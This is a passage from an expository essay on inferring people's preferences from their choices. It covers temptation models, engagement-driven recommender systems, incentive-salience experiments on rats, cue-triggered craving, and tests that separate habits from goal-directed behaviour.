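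Occasional slips at lunch would not help much in separating $u$ from $v$, because they reveal at most the sum $u+v$. Someone who values the meals at 5 and 4 and feels no temptation makes the same choices at lunch as the person who resists. Choices between menus can reveal $u$ and $v$ separately. If the restaurant replaces the hamburger with one whose pull is 2.5, the menu's value to the person who resists falls from 3 to 2.5, though she still eats the vegetarian dish. Gul and Pesendorfer use lotteries over meals to turn such comparisons into numbers.

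The method assumes that the person foresees at breakfast what will tempt her at noon. Someone who doesn't will see no point in choosing a vegetarian restaurant, and will look like a person who feels no temptation. The method also assumes that a preference for a short menu comes from a wish to avoid temptation rather than, say, a dislike of making decisions.

Another assumption, *set betweenness*, is that if she prefers menu $A$ to menu $B$, the combined menu is no better than $A$ and no worse than $B$. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this could fail if temptations add up. Their formula also implies that adding a third meal never reverses the choice between the first two, which seems too strict if resisting gets harder as temptation grows. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini discuss a choice among broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream. Suppose these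 are worth 20, 12 and 5 in the long run and give immediate pleasures of 0, 2 and 4, and that resisting lowers her utility by the square of the pleasure given up.

| Menu | Broccoli | Yogurt | Ice cream | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli and yogurt | 20 − 4 = 16 | 12 | not offered | Broccoli |
| All three | 20 − 16 = 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 | 5 | Yogurt |

She settled for yogurt because resisting the ice cream completely was too hard. An analyst who saw only the second menu would wrongly conclude that she prefers yogurt to broccoli. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to cases like this, where each additional bit of self-control is harder than the last.

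### A user who keeps scrolling

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply the idea to online media. A user sees posts or videos one after another. Each item appeals to her impulsive side with probability $p$, and if it does, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise her reflective side decides. After each item, the reflective side remains interested with probability $q$. While it is interested, an item is worth $v$ on average (this $v$ is not the temptation in the menu formula). Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth $W$ to her.

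Her session has two phases. In the first, she is still interested and stays. The expected number of items is

$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

and each brings her a net gain of $v - W$. In the second phase she has lost interest, but she can leave only when an item fails to catch her impulsive side. The expected number of further items is

$$p + p^2 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and each one costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. Adding the phases gives the two formulas in the paper:

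$$\text{Session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\quad \text{Net utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective side foresees both phases and doesn't open the app if net utility is negative. The table shows what happens as the items become more tempting, with $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$.

| Impulse probability $p$ | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
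| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (14 if she opened the app) | 0 (−4 if she opened the app) |

Suppose the platform's owners want only to please her, but can measure only how long she stays, not how much she benefits. If $p$ were zero, longer sessions would mean that she stayed interested for longer, so session length would be a sensible guide. When $p$ is above zero, sessions can get longer while she benefits less. The owners try increasingly tempting content, see sessions grow from 5 items to 6, 9 and 10, and conclude each time that they have improved the service. Then she quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only $p$ varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero. The owners' mistake comes from their model of the user, so they would make it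 even if they had no advertisements to sell.

Longer records don't solve the problem, because swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change how often sessions of each length occur. For example, if $v=4$ and $W=1$, a user with $q=0.8$ and $p=0.5$ has a net utility of 14, while a user with $q=0.5$ and $p=0.8$ has a net utility of 2. Both average six items per session, and no number of sessions would distinguish them. The value $v$ doesn't appear in the formula for session length, so it affects the record only by determining whether the user comes.

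Tempting content can benefit the user, because items that appeal to her impulsive side may also be better. Suppose that $v = 2 + p$ and $q$ stays at 0.8. Her net utility grows from 5 at $p=0$ to about 6.5 at $p=0.55$, then falls. Session length keeps growing until $p$ is about 0.90, where she sees between 14 and 15 items and her net utility is zero.

Engagement can also be misleading when no impulse is involved, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide when little of the content is tempting and all of it is about equally valuable.

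Page design also affects how often people click on impulse. If each thumbnail independently has a 20 percent chance of triggering an impulsive click, a page with five of them has a 67 percent chance of triggering at least one. More options also help the reflective side find something good, so if an experiment finds longer sessions with five thumbnails, either effect could be responsible, or both.

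Better evidence comes from decisions that the reflective side controls. Opening the app is such a decision, much like choosing a restaurant, so if sessions lengthen while fewer people visit, the content has probably become more tempting and less worthwhile. Suggesting a break can also help, because users who are still interested will carry on afterward and those who have lost interest get a chance to leave. But some people may leave because the break annoyed them. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about how a feature affects users, which data alone can't supply.

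### What it costs users to steer an algorithm

Users can also try to change what an algorithm shows them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. In one of his examples, an algorithm recommends music to maximize listening time. The user wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective side decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive side decides how long she then listens.

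Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to her and one by the singer is worth 8, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. If most other users are happy with the singer, the algorithm starts with the singer. Accepting every time gives her 8 per recommendation. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but the refusal reveals what kind of user she is, and she gets 10 every time from then on. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per recommendation, refusing is better if

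$$\frac{10\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{8}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if } \gamma > 0.8$$

Shirali expresses this as a horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which must exceed

$$\frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}} = \frac{10}{10-8} = 5 \text{ recommendations}$$

where $r$ is the reward from each kind of music. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look 10 recommendations ahead, because she would give up more now and gain less later.

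A signal that takes a little effort makes this easier. Suppose she can press a button to show her lack of interest, and the effort lowers her payoff by 1. If she presses it, she can accept the singer just under half the time and calm music will still be the better choice for the algorithm. The first step now gives her about $0.5 \times 8 - 1 = 3$ instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because it lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without turning down the singer, whom she partly enjoys, every time.

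These results are theoretical and rest on optimistic assumptions about the algorithm. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves, so a single refusal is enough. If it took ten refusals, the required horizon would be about 45 recommendations by the same calculation.

Steering makes the record harder for an analyst to interpret. If the person looks only four recommendations ahead, she accepts every song by the singer, exactly as someone who prefers the singer while working would. If she looks six ahead, she refuses songs that would have been worth 8 to her, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that she dislikes them.

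### Whether the long-run self speaks for the person

All these models judge a person's choices by the preferences of the forward-looking self, but for different reasons. Fudenberg and Levine have the best reason, which is that their two selves enjoy the same things, so the long-run self already counts everything the short-run self cares about. They add that the right standard is less obvious when the two selves have different tastes in the present. Kleinberg and colleagues simply adopt the reflective side's view and call its preferences the user's "actual" preferences, with the quotation marks in the original.

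That decision affects the results. In their model, the items a user sees after losing interest are worth nothing, even if her impulsive side enjoys them. Suppose each gives her a pleasure of $e$ that ought to count. Her net utility is then

$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} + \frac{p\,(e-W)}{1-p}$$

With $v=2$, $W=1$, $q=0.8$ and $p=0.8$, it is 1 if $e=0$, 5 if $e=1$ and 7 if $e=1.5$. Once $e$ exceeds $W$, more tempting content makes her better off. If her reflective side still ignores this pleasure when deciding whether to open the app, her behavior is the same in every case.

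The user's decision to stay away at $p=0.9$ is evidence that, before opening the app, she doesn't think the extra items are worth her time. But it doesn't show whether that view should prevail, because in the model, only her reflective side makes that decision.

People who plan ahead also make mistakes. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) report that one of them ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. Perhaps that person gave in to temptation every evening, or perhaps the order expressed an ambition rather than something they would have enjoyed. The analyst observes only the person who placed the order, and that person may differ from an ideal planner, who maximizes enjoyment over time and would not order a film that gave none.

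Brain research also doesn't settle which self has more authority. Fudenberg and Levine cite imaging studies that associate impulsive and planned behavior with different areas of the brain. Even if this is right, it shows only that two processes exist. The analyst gives one of them more authority, as with the inner rational agent.

When temptation is so strong that the person always gives in, Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts exactly the same behavior as Strotz's model of changing preferences. In both, she would choose a vegetarian restaurant in the morning but eat a hamburger at lunch if she could get one. Her choice of restaurant or meal therefore can't show which model is right, even though they disagree about whether taking the hamburger away makes her better off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model it does, without qualification, because her preferences never changed. In Strotz's, she really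 does prefer the hamburger at lunch, so removing it helps her morning self but harms her lunchtime self.

Assuming that the planner is right is safest when the person agrees with the planner even while tempted. Thaler's guests thanked him for taking away the nuts while they were still waiting for dinner, so they did not approve only in calm hindsight. If half of them had asked for the bowl back, he would have needed another reason to side with their planners.

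## Modeling cravings triggered by cues

Two-self models don't explain the impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, give each post a probability $p$ of appealing to the user's impulsive side, but don't ask why some posts do and others don't. One possible answer, which neuroscientists have studied in detail, is incentive salience, the pull that a reward or its cue acquires. An analyst who could measure this pull separately might be able to subtract it from a person's choices and infer their preferences from what remains.

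### Evidence that "wanting" is not liking

To separate "wanting" from liking, researchers need a measure of liking that does not depend on what an animal chooses, so they use facial reactions. Sweet tastes make human babies, apes and rats lick their lips or stick out their tongues, and bitter tastes make them gape. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, review experiments in which drugs change the pursuit of a reward without changing these reactions. Suppressing dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes animals pursue a reward less but like it as much as before. Amphetamine, which activates dopamine systems, makes them pursue it more without changing how much they like it.

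*Cue-transfer tests*, which psychologists call Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, show how a cue affects behavior. A rat first learns that sugar follows a cue, whatever the rat does. Separately, it learns to press a lever for sugar. The experimenters then withhold the sugar, present the cue for 30 seconds at a time and count the presses. The rat has never pressed the lever while the cue was present, so habit can't explain the extra presses that the cue produces. In one test, amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, increased this extra pressing. It did not increase pressing when the cue was absent, nor did it increase facial signs of liking.

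A cue can also make people want something more without their noticing the cue. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to be aware of them. They then poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and were willing to pay much more for it than people who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect, and neither kind of face affected people who weren't thirsty. The participants' mood ratings did not change. Economists often measure what a good is worth to people by what they will pay for it, but in this experiment that amount depended on faces the participants didn't know they had seen.

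An animal can learn what a cue predicts without being drawn to the cue itself. When a lever slides out of the wall just before food arrives, some rats rush to the lever and bite it, while others go to the food tray. Both groups have learned what the lever predicts, but Berridge and colleagues report that the lever-biters will also learn a new task just to make the lever appear.

### The salt experiment

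Stronger evidence that "wanting" differs from learned value comes from an experiment in which the two should have had opposite effects. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained twelve rats with three levers. Whenever the first lever appeared, a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The second lever predicted sugar water, and the third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

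The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state none of the rats had experienced. The next day they presented the levers again, without any salt or sugar. As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change.

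Before the test, the rats had only ever found the solution disgusting, so any average of past experience would have been negative. Learning also fails to explain why the lever lost much of its attraction once the rats' salt balance had returned to normal. They had tasted the strong solution again later on the test day and shown clear signs of liking it, so their latest experience of it was pleasant.

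The experiment separates "wanting" from learned value, but not from liking, which changed in the same direction. It also doesn't suggest that cravings are mistakes. The rats needed salt, and the craving served that need when experience would have misled them. Robinson and Berridge mention Kenyan elephants that reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a cave where they once chewed salty rock. An analyst who treated every cue-driven choice as an error would wrongly discard both the rats' choices and the elephants'.

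### A factor for the state of the body

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such reversals. It starts from the value that an animal has learned to attach to a cue and adjusts it for the animal's present state:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t,\kappa) + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \tilde r(r_t,\kappa) = \kappa\, r_t \ \text{ or } \ r_t + \log \kappa$$

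Here $\tilde V(s_t)$ is the pull of the cue at time $t$, $r_t$ is the reward the animal has learned to associate with it, and $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is the discounted value of what comes later. The positive number $\kappa$ represents the state of the body and brain. If that state is the same as during learning, $\kappa = 1$ and the pull equals the learned value. Hunger or a drug can raise $\kappa$, and a full stomach can lower it. Each appetite has its own $\kappa$, which is why a need for salt changed the rats' response to the salt lever but not to the sugar lever.

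The model has two forms because multiplying by a positive number can't turn disgust into attraction. With a learned value of −1.3 and $\kappa = 5$, multiplication gives −6.5, which would make the salt lever more repulsive. Addition gives $-1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31$, a mild attraction. Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would make the most disgusting of several salt solutions the most attractive.

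Zhang and colleagues point out that the multiplicative form is equivalent to quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If $\kappa$ multiplies every immediate reward, a person ranks options as if she had a present-bias factor of $1/\kappa$, so $\kappa = 2$ corresponds to a factor of 0.5. But a craving for salt should not make anyone impatient for money. An analyst who uses choices about snacks to estimate a single present-bias factor for a person may be measuring her hunger at the time.

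To test the multiplicative form, the researchers played rats one sound, then a second sound, then gave them sugar. No reward follows the first sound directly, so its pull is $\gamma r$, while the pull of the second is $\kappa r$. Raising $\kappa$ should therefore strengthen only the second sound's pull. Amphetamine and earlier binges on the drug both made cells in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, fire more in response to the second sound. Neither increased the response to the first sound, which is the better predictor, or to the sugar.

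Zhang and colleagues identify "wanting" with *decision utility*, the value that drives a choice, and contrast it with *predicted utility*, the value the chooser expects. In this model, a want is irrational when its decision utility far exceeds its predicted utility. To apply this definition, an analyst needs to measure the person's expectations without inferring them from her choices.

### Craving or planning

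Five years later, in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014), Berridge and the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan argued that this formula describes the result of the salt experiment without explaining it. They distinguish two ways of valuing a cue. A *model-free* system stores a running value, but not what the value was for. A *model-based* system stores what leads to what, and computes the value when it is needed. A stored value of −1.3 contains no information about salt, so it can't explain why a need for salt changed the response to only one lever. The rats must have remembered that this lever meant saltiness, and valued saltiness according to their present state.

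This account makes the craving look much like a goal-directed preference, because the behavior changed as soon as the outcome became more valuable, which is the usual sign that an action serves a goal. But nibbling the metal lever had never brought salt, so the rats were not carrying out a plan to get some. The process may be quite simple, because rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports complex thought, can still revalue cues when they need salt. In some other experiments, rats that had learned to work for salt did not work harder for it when depleted until they had tasted it in that state. Their deliberate pursuit of salt was slower to adjust than the craving in the lever experiment.

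Models without a separate term for cue-triggered cravings also fit the same behavior. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses a reinforcement learning agent with a drive that tracks how far the body is from balance. In such a model, salt is worth more to a salt-depleted animal, so approaching it is no more impulsive than drinking when thirsty.

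### Hot modes and changed tastes

Economists have built the two interpretations into models of addiction. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) assumes that a person switches between a *cold mode* and a *hot mode*. In the cold mode, he considers all his options and their consequences, including the risk of meeting tempting cues later. A cue can put him into the hot mode, in which he takes the drug whatever his preferences are. Past use makes him more sensitive to such cues, and he knows this and tries to manage it. An early draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), attributes mistaken use to an incomplete picture of the decision, with cues changing how the brain represents the problem without changing the underlying preferences. Use in the hot mode is a mistake whenever he would have abstained in the cold mode.

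Laibson (2001), in *A cue-theory of consumption*, starts from the same psychological finding, that repeatedly pairing a cue with a good lets the cue influence consumption. He models this effect as rational choice. The cue raises the marginal utility of consuming, the benefit of having a little more, so a smoker who lights up at the sight of an ashtray is doing what she most wants at that moment. Smoking in response to a cue is therefore not an error in this model, though her tastes can change quickly and she may pay to avoid cues.

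### Two readings of the crisps

The crisps example shows how little choices reveal about which model is right. The person buys on 70 percent of evenings when the display is visible and on 20 percent when a cloth covers it. Suppose first that the display triggers a hot mode with probability $h$, in which the person always buys, and that otherwise the person behaves as on covered evenings. Then

$$0.7 = h + (1-h)\times 0.2, \quad\text{so}\quad h = \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.625$$

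If the display triggers impulses without changing what the person wants, the utility of buying is −1.39 every evening, and about six of the seven purchases made with the display in view were impulses. In Laibson's reading, none of the purchases are impulses ($h = 0$). The display changes what the person wants, raising the utility of buying from −1.39 to +0.85.

Both readings fit the two percentages exactly, and so do many mixtures of them. If impulses occur with probability $h$ and the display may also change what the person wants, the analyst can choose any $h$ from 0 up to 0.7 and solve for the utility.

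| Probability of an impulse, $h$ | Share of other evenings on which the person buys | Utility of buying with the display visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | +0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.625 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 0.65 | 14% | −1.79 |

Whether the person prefers crisps when they are in view depends on whether $h$ is below or above 0.4, and we cannot determine $h$ from the record.

The additive model of Zhang and colleagues shows the problem even more plainly. Suppose the display adds $\log\kappa = 2.23$ to the pull of the crisps ($\kappa \approx 9.3$). The total is again +0.85, and the Boltzmann formula gives the same choice probabilities as Laibson's reading. The two accounts differ only in whether the analyst counts the extra 2.23 as part of what the person wants.

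### What tests can add

Three assumptions would support the impulse reading:

- *Stable preferences*: the display doesn't change how much the person wants crisps.
- *A known trigger*: impulses occur only when the display is visible.
- *Independence from outcome value*: the chance of an impulse does not depend on how good the crisps are.

The first two are enough to give $h = 0.625$, and the third allows a devaluation test, in which the outcome is made less valuable. Suppose the person learns that the crisps are stale, which lowers the utility of buying by 3 points. If impulses are independent of value, the person still buys on about 63 percent of evenings with the display in view. If the display changes what the person wants and there are no impulses, purchases fall to about 10 percent of those evenings.

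A result near 63 percent would be strong evidence of an impulse, but a result near 10 percent would not rule out a craving. In the salt experiment, the pull of the cue changed as soon as the value of the outcome did, but in other experiments it did not. Dayan and Berridge discuss a 2004 study by Holland in which the experimenter devalued a food. The rats then put their heads into the food dish less often, but they still worked harder for the food when its cue appeared. Dayan and Berridge suggest that with long training, the memory of a particular food may blur into something like "tasty food", which the devaluation doesn't affect. Similarly, the smell of cooking in the street can make people hungry before they know what the food is.

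Cue-transfer tests and physiological measures are more useful for checking the trigger. If the smell of the shop also sets off an impulse on one covered evening in ten, the utility of buying is −2.08 instead of −1.39, and $h$ is 0.66. To test for this, an analyst could present the smell while the person works at another task to earn crisps, and see whether they work harder. In animals, brain recordings can provide similar evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that after salt depletion, cells in the ventral pallidum responded to a tone that predicted salt at least as strongly as to one that predicted sugar.

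Neither method shows that acting on the pull is a mistake. If a cue makes crisps more valuable to someone, as in Laibson's theory, she should work harder for them too. Brain activity is equally ambiguous. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt normally reduced the activity of dopamine cells in rats, but when the rats were depleted of salt and needed it most, the taste produced peaks larger than those for sugar.

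The remaining assumption is that preferences are stable. Both economic models predict that people will avoid cues, so someone who crosses the road to avoid the display does not necessarily regard her purchases as mistakes. A cue can make consuming more attractive than abstaining while making both worse than they were without it. The table gives one possible set of utilities for each interpretation, with walking past a covered display set to 0.

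| Situation | Walk past | Buy |
|---|---|---|
| Display covered | 0 | −1.39 |
| Display visible, impulse reading | 0 | −1.39 |
| Display visible, changed wants | −2 | −1.15 |

In the impulse reading, the display harms her only by making her buy. In the other reading, it gives her a craving that is unpleasant to resist, and buying is the best way to relieve it. In either case, she would pay to keep the display covered.

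Whether she would accept a ban would be more informative. Suppose she can ask the shopkeeper in the morning not to serve her that evening, but to leave the display in view. In the impulse reading, the ban prevents a purchase worth −1.39 to her. In the changed-wants reading, it leaves her with −2 instead of −1.15, so she should refuse it. But if she accepts, she may be putting her morning tastes first, like the diner in Strotz's model. A ban lasting several months would be even harder to interpret, since under Laibson's theory she might accept it to weaken the link between seeing crisps and eating them.

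### Ainslie's objection

Ainslie doubts that "wanting" is a separate force. A person can choose between giving in to a craving and doing almost anything else, so the craving and its alternatives must compete on a common scale. He calls that scale reward, which he defines as whatever makes the behavior it follows more likely to recur. If people choose "wanted" options over the alternatives, those options must be rewarding. He suggests that the reward is very brief and comes early, as for a smoker who lights a cigarette and soon stubs it out. A hyperbolic discounter would keep seeking such a reward even if it brought little satisfaction overall. As evidence, he notes that people and animals work vigorously to repeat electrical stimulation of the brain's dopamine areas, but often don't start again after a break.

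Ainslie is right that a common scale is necessary, but the model of Zhang and colleagues already has one, since $\kappa$ changes a number that is compared with other numbers. The disagreement is partly about what "reward" means. Ainslie counts anything that reinforces a behavior as reward, whether or not the person enjoys it or expects to. The finding that amphetamine increases effort without increasing signs of liking is therefore compatible with his view.

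The crisps example shows a more substantial difference. The crisps are equally close on both kinds of evening, so discounting a fixed reward can't explain why the person buys them more often when they are in view. Ainslie would have to say that the display changes the reward itself. On his account, an appetite fades when people are confident that they won't give in and grows when they see signs that they might, and the sight of the crisps could be such a sign. If so, a firm personal rule against buying crisps should weaken the craving even with the display in view, whereas a craving that depended only on the cue and the state of the body should persist despite the rule.

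### Where the normative assumption enters

None of these models separates a craving from a changed preference without a normative assumption. Bernheim and Rangel assume that addicts' drug use is often a mistake. Laibson puts the cue's effect into the utility function, which leaves no room for that kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues judge a want by what the person expects from the reward, but one could reasonably object that intensely wanting something is itself a reason to have it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no model fitted only to choices can avoid such an assumption. Using the evidence from brains and faces to show that a choice was wrong also requires one.

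Psychological evidence can still make one assumption much more reasonable than another. If someone buys crisps that she knows are stale, doesn't enjoy them, and had asked the shopkeeper that morning not to serve her, few people would insist that she got what she wanted. But cues also trigger choices that hardly anyone would call errors. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* models a person as a "hot" and a "cold" self, in which a cue gives the hot self more weight in the decision. In one of its examples, a picture of a starving child makes someone want to donate. If people gave on 70 percent of occasions when they saw the picture and on 20 percent when they didn't, the same calculation would attribute most of the donations to impulse.

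## Telling habits from goal-directed choices

People also buy crisps out of habit, without craving them, after years of stopping at the same shop on the way home. Such a habit doesn't depend on a tempting display, and it produces the same purchase record as a steady liking for crisps. Psychologists try to tell the two apart by changing what an action leads to, or by modeling how people respond to wins and losses.

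### Making the outcome worthless

The *outcome-devaluation test* comes from experiments on rats, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. It has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
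3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

The third step withholds pellets because otherwise the rat could find out by pressing that it no longer wanted them. Without pellets, it will press less only if it knows that the lever used to produce them and takes into account what they are worth to it now. Moderately trained rats press less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, so experimenters conclude that in those rats the surroundings trigger pressing regardless of what the pellets are worth.

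Only one published experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown that longer training has this effect in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce it. In the table, Bayes factors above 1 favor the explanation that training made no difference to the effect of devaluation, and those below 1 favor the explanation that it did.

| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor |
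|---|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 4.0 |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.7 |

In the shock experiment, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. People's responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percent, compared with 2 percent for the other wrist. The two training groups did not differ reliably. The snack experiments closely followed Tricomi's procedure. In Amsterdam, the three-day group pressed 11,407 times on average during training and the one-day group 2,105 times, but both groups cut back about equally on pressing for the snack they had just eaten their fill of.

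The first two results are inconclusive and the other three are moderate evidence against an effect. These results don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, so three days may be too few. They also cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat stale popcorn there, but the habit didn't predict what they ate in a meeting room.

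Later attempts have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone app made people less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, but the experimenters had to exclude 30 to 50 percent of participants and had not yet compared the results with real-life habits. Another standard test changes the rules so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test also failed to detect habits in people.

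Someone who keeps responding for an outcome that has lost its value may have weak goal-directed control rather than a strong habit. In the snack experiments, people could also have been earning food to eat later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Among 107 people, longer training again produced no more habitual responding. A cluster of 36 people adjusted less than the other 71, but they also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant, so some of them may have misunderstood the change and pursued that outcome deliberately.

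### Leaving no time to think

A habit might be hidden because people usually have time to override it. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that tested this. People learned to press a different key for each of four signals. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. Everyone then learned that the keys for two of the signals had been swapped. When people had very little time to respond, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

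In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) asked whether time pressure would also reveal habits in a devaluation test. Two groups had the same training, 1,440 trials over six days. Then one group (28 people) had to switch responses to some signals, and the other (29 people) had to stop responding to signals for an outcome that had lost its value. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

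In the switching group, old responses were 28 percentage points less common at the longest preparation times than at the shortest. In the devaluation group, they became slightly more common, partly because two people did the opposite of what the instructions asked. Rushed people often did nothing, which counts as an error when the task is to switch but as self-control when the task is to stop. After correcting for this, Rafei and colleagues found that habitual responding also fell with preparation time in the devaluation group, but by much less.

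Some of the remaining errors may have come from false beliefs. Participants' knowledge of which outcome went with which signal fell from 93 percent correct in the first session to 79 percent in the last. They received corrections before the test, but those who had remembered less still tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued outcomes.

### The two-step task

The other approach is to look for the influence of two systems in the same series of choices. The model-free system relies on stored values, while the model-based system calculates them when needed. Researchers often treat model-free learning as habit and model-based learning as goal-directed control.

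In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the two systems would respond differently to the same reward. On each of 201 trials, 17 people chose between two symbols, here called A and B. A led to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue screen 30 percent, and B did the reverse. On either screen, the participants chose between two more symbols, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying out.

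Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner is more likely to choose A again, because a win followed it. A model-based learner is more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads to the blue screen.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
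| Rare transition, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats |

These are tendencies rather than certainties. Daw and colleagues found signs of both, and fitted a model in which the value of each first choice is a weighted average:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{MB}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}(a)$$

$Q_{\text{MB}}$ and $Q_{\text{MF}}$ are the model-based and model-free values, and $w$ is the weight on planning. In the example, suppose that every value starts at 0.5 and that a win moves a value halfway to 1. The winning symbol on the blue screen is now worth 0.75. If the model-free system gives A full credit for the win, A is also worth 0.75 and B is still worth 0.5. The model-based values are

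$$Q_{\text{MB}}(A) = 0.7\times 0.5 + 0.3\times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$Q_{\text{MB}}(B) = 0.3\times 0.5 + 0.7\times 0.75 = 0.675$$

The median estimate of $w$ in the experiment was 0.39. With that weight, A is worth about 0.68 and B about 0.57, so this person tends to repeat A. She would favor B only if $w$ were above about 0.71.

The estimate depends on what participants think the task is. In an earlier experiment, rewards affected choices in a way that neither the model-based nor the model-free system predicts, and Feher da Silva and Hare concluded that people had misunderstood the task (*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*). They rewrote the instructions in more detail, as a story with physical causes and effects. Choices were then mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence (*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, 2020).

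Their simulations show that someone who only plans but misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of the two learners. For instance, a participant who believes that the transitions change over time might take one rare transition as a sign that A now leads to blue. She would then choose A again to reach blue, and the model would classify this choice as model-free. Conversely, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that, after small changes to the design, purely model-free learners can produce the pattern that usually indicates planning.

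Model-free learning is also probably not the same as habit. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task were more sensitive to devaluation, while model-free learning was unrelated to that sensitivity. In the phone-app experiment, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behavior. The evidence therefore does not support reading $1-w$ as the strength of someone's habits.

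### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose in *Habits without values* that habits contain no record of reward. An action becomes habitual just because the person keeps taking it. A simple version gives each action $a$ a habit strength $H(a)$ between 0 and 1, and updates it after every choice:

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,\big[c(a) - H(a)\big]$$

Here $c(a)$ is 1 if the person took the action and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ sets how fast habits change. With $\alpha = 0.1$, ten repetitions in a row raise the habit's strength from 0 to 0.65, whether or not they had good results.

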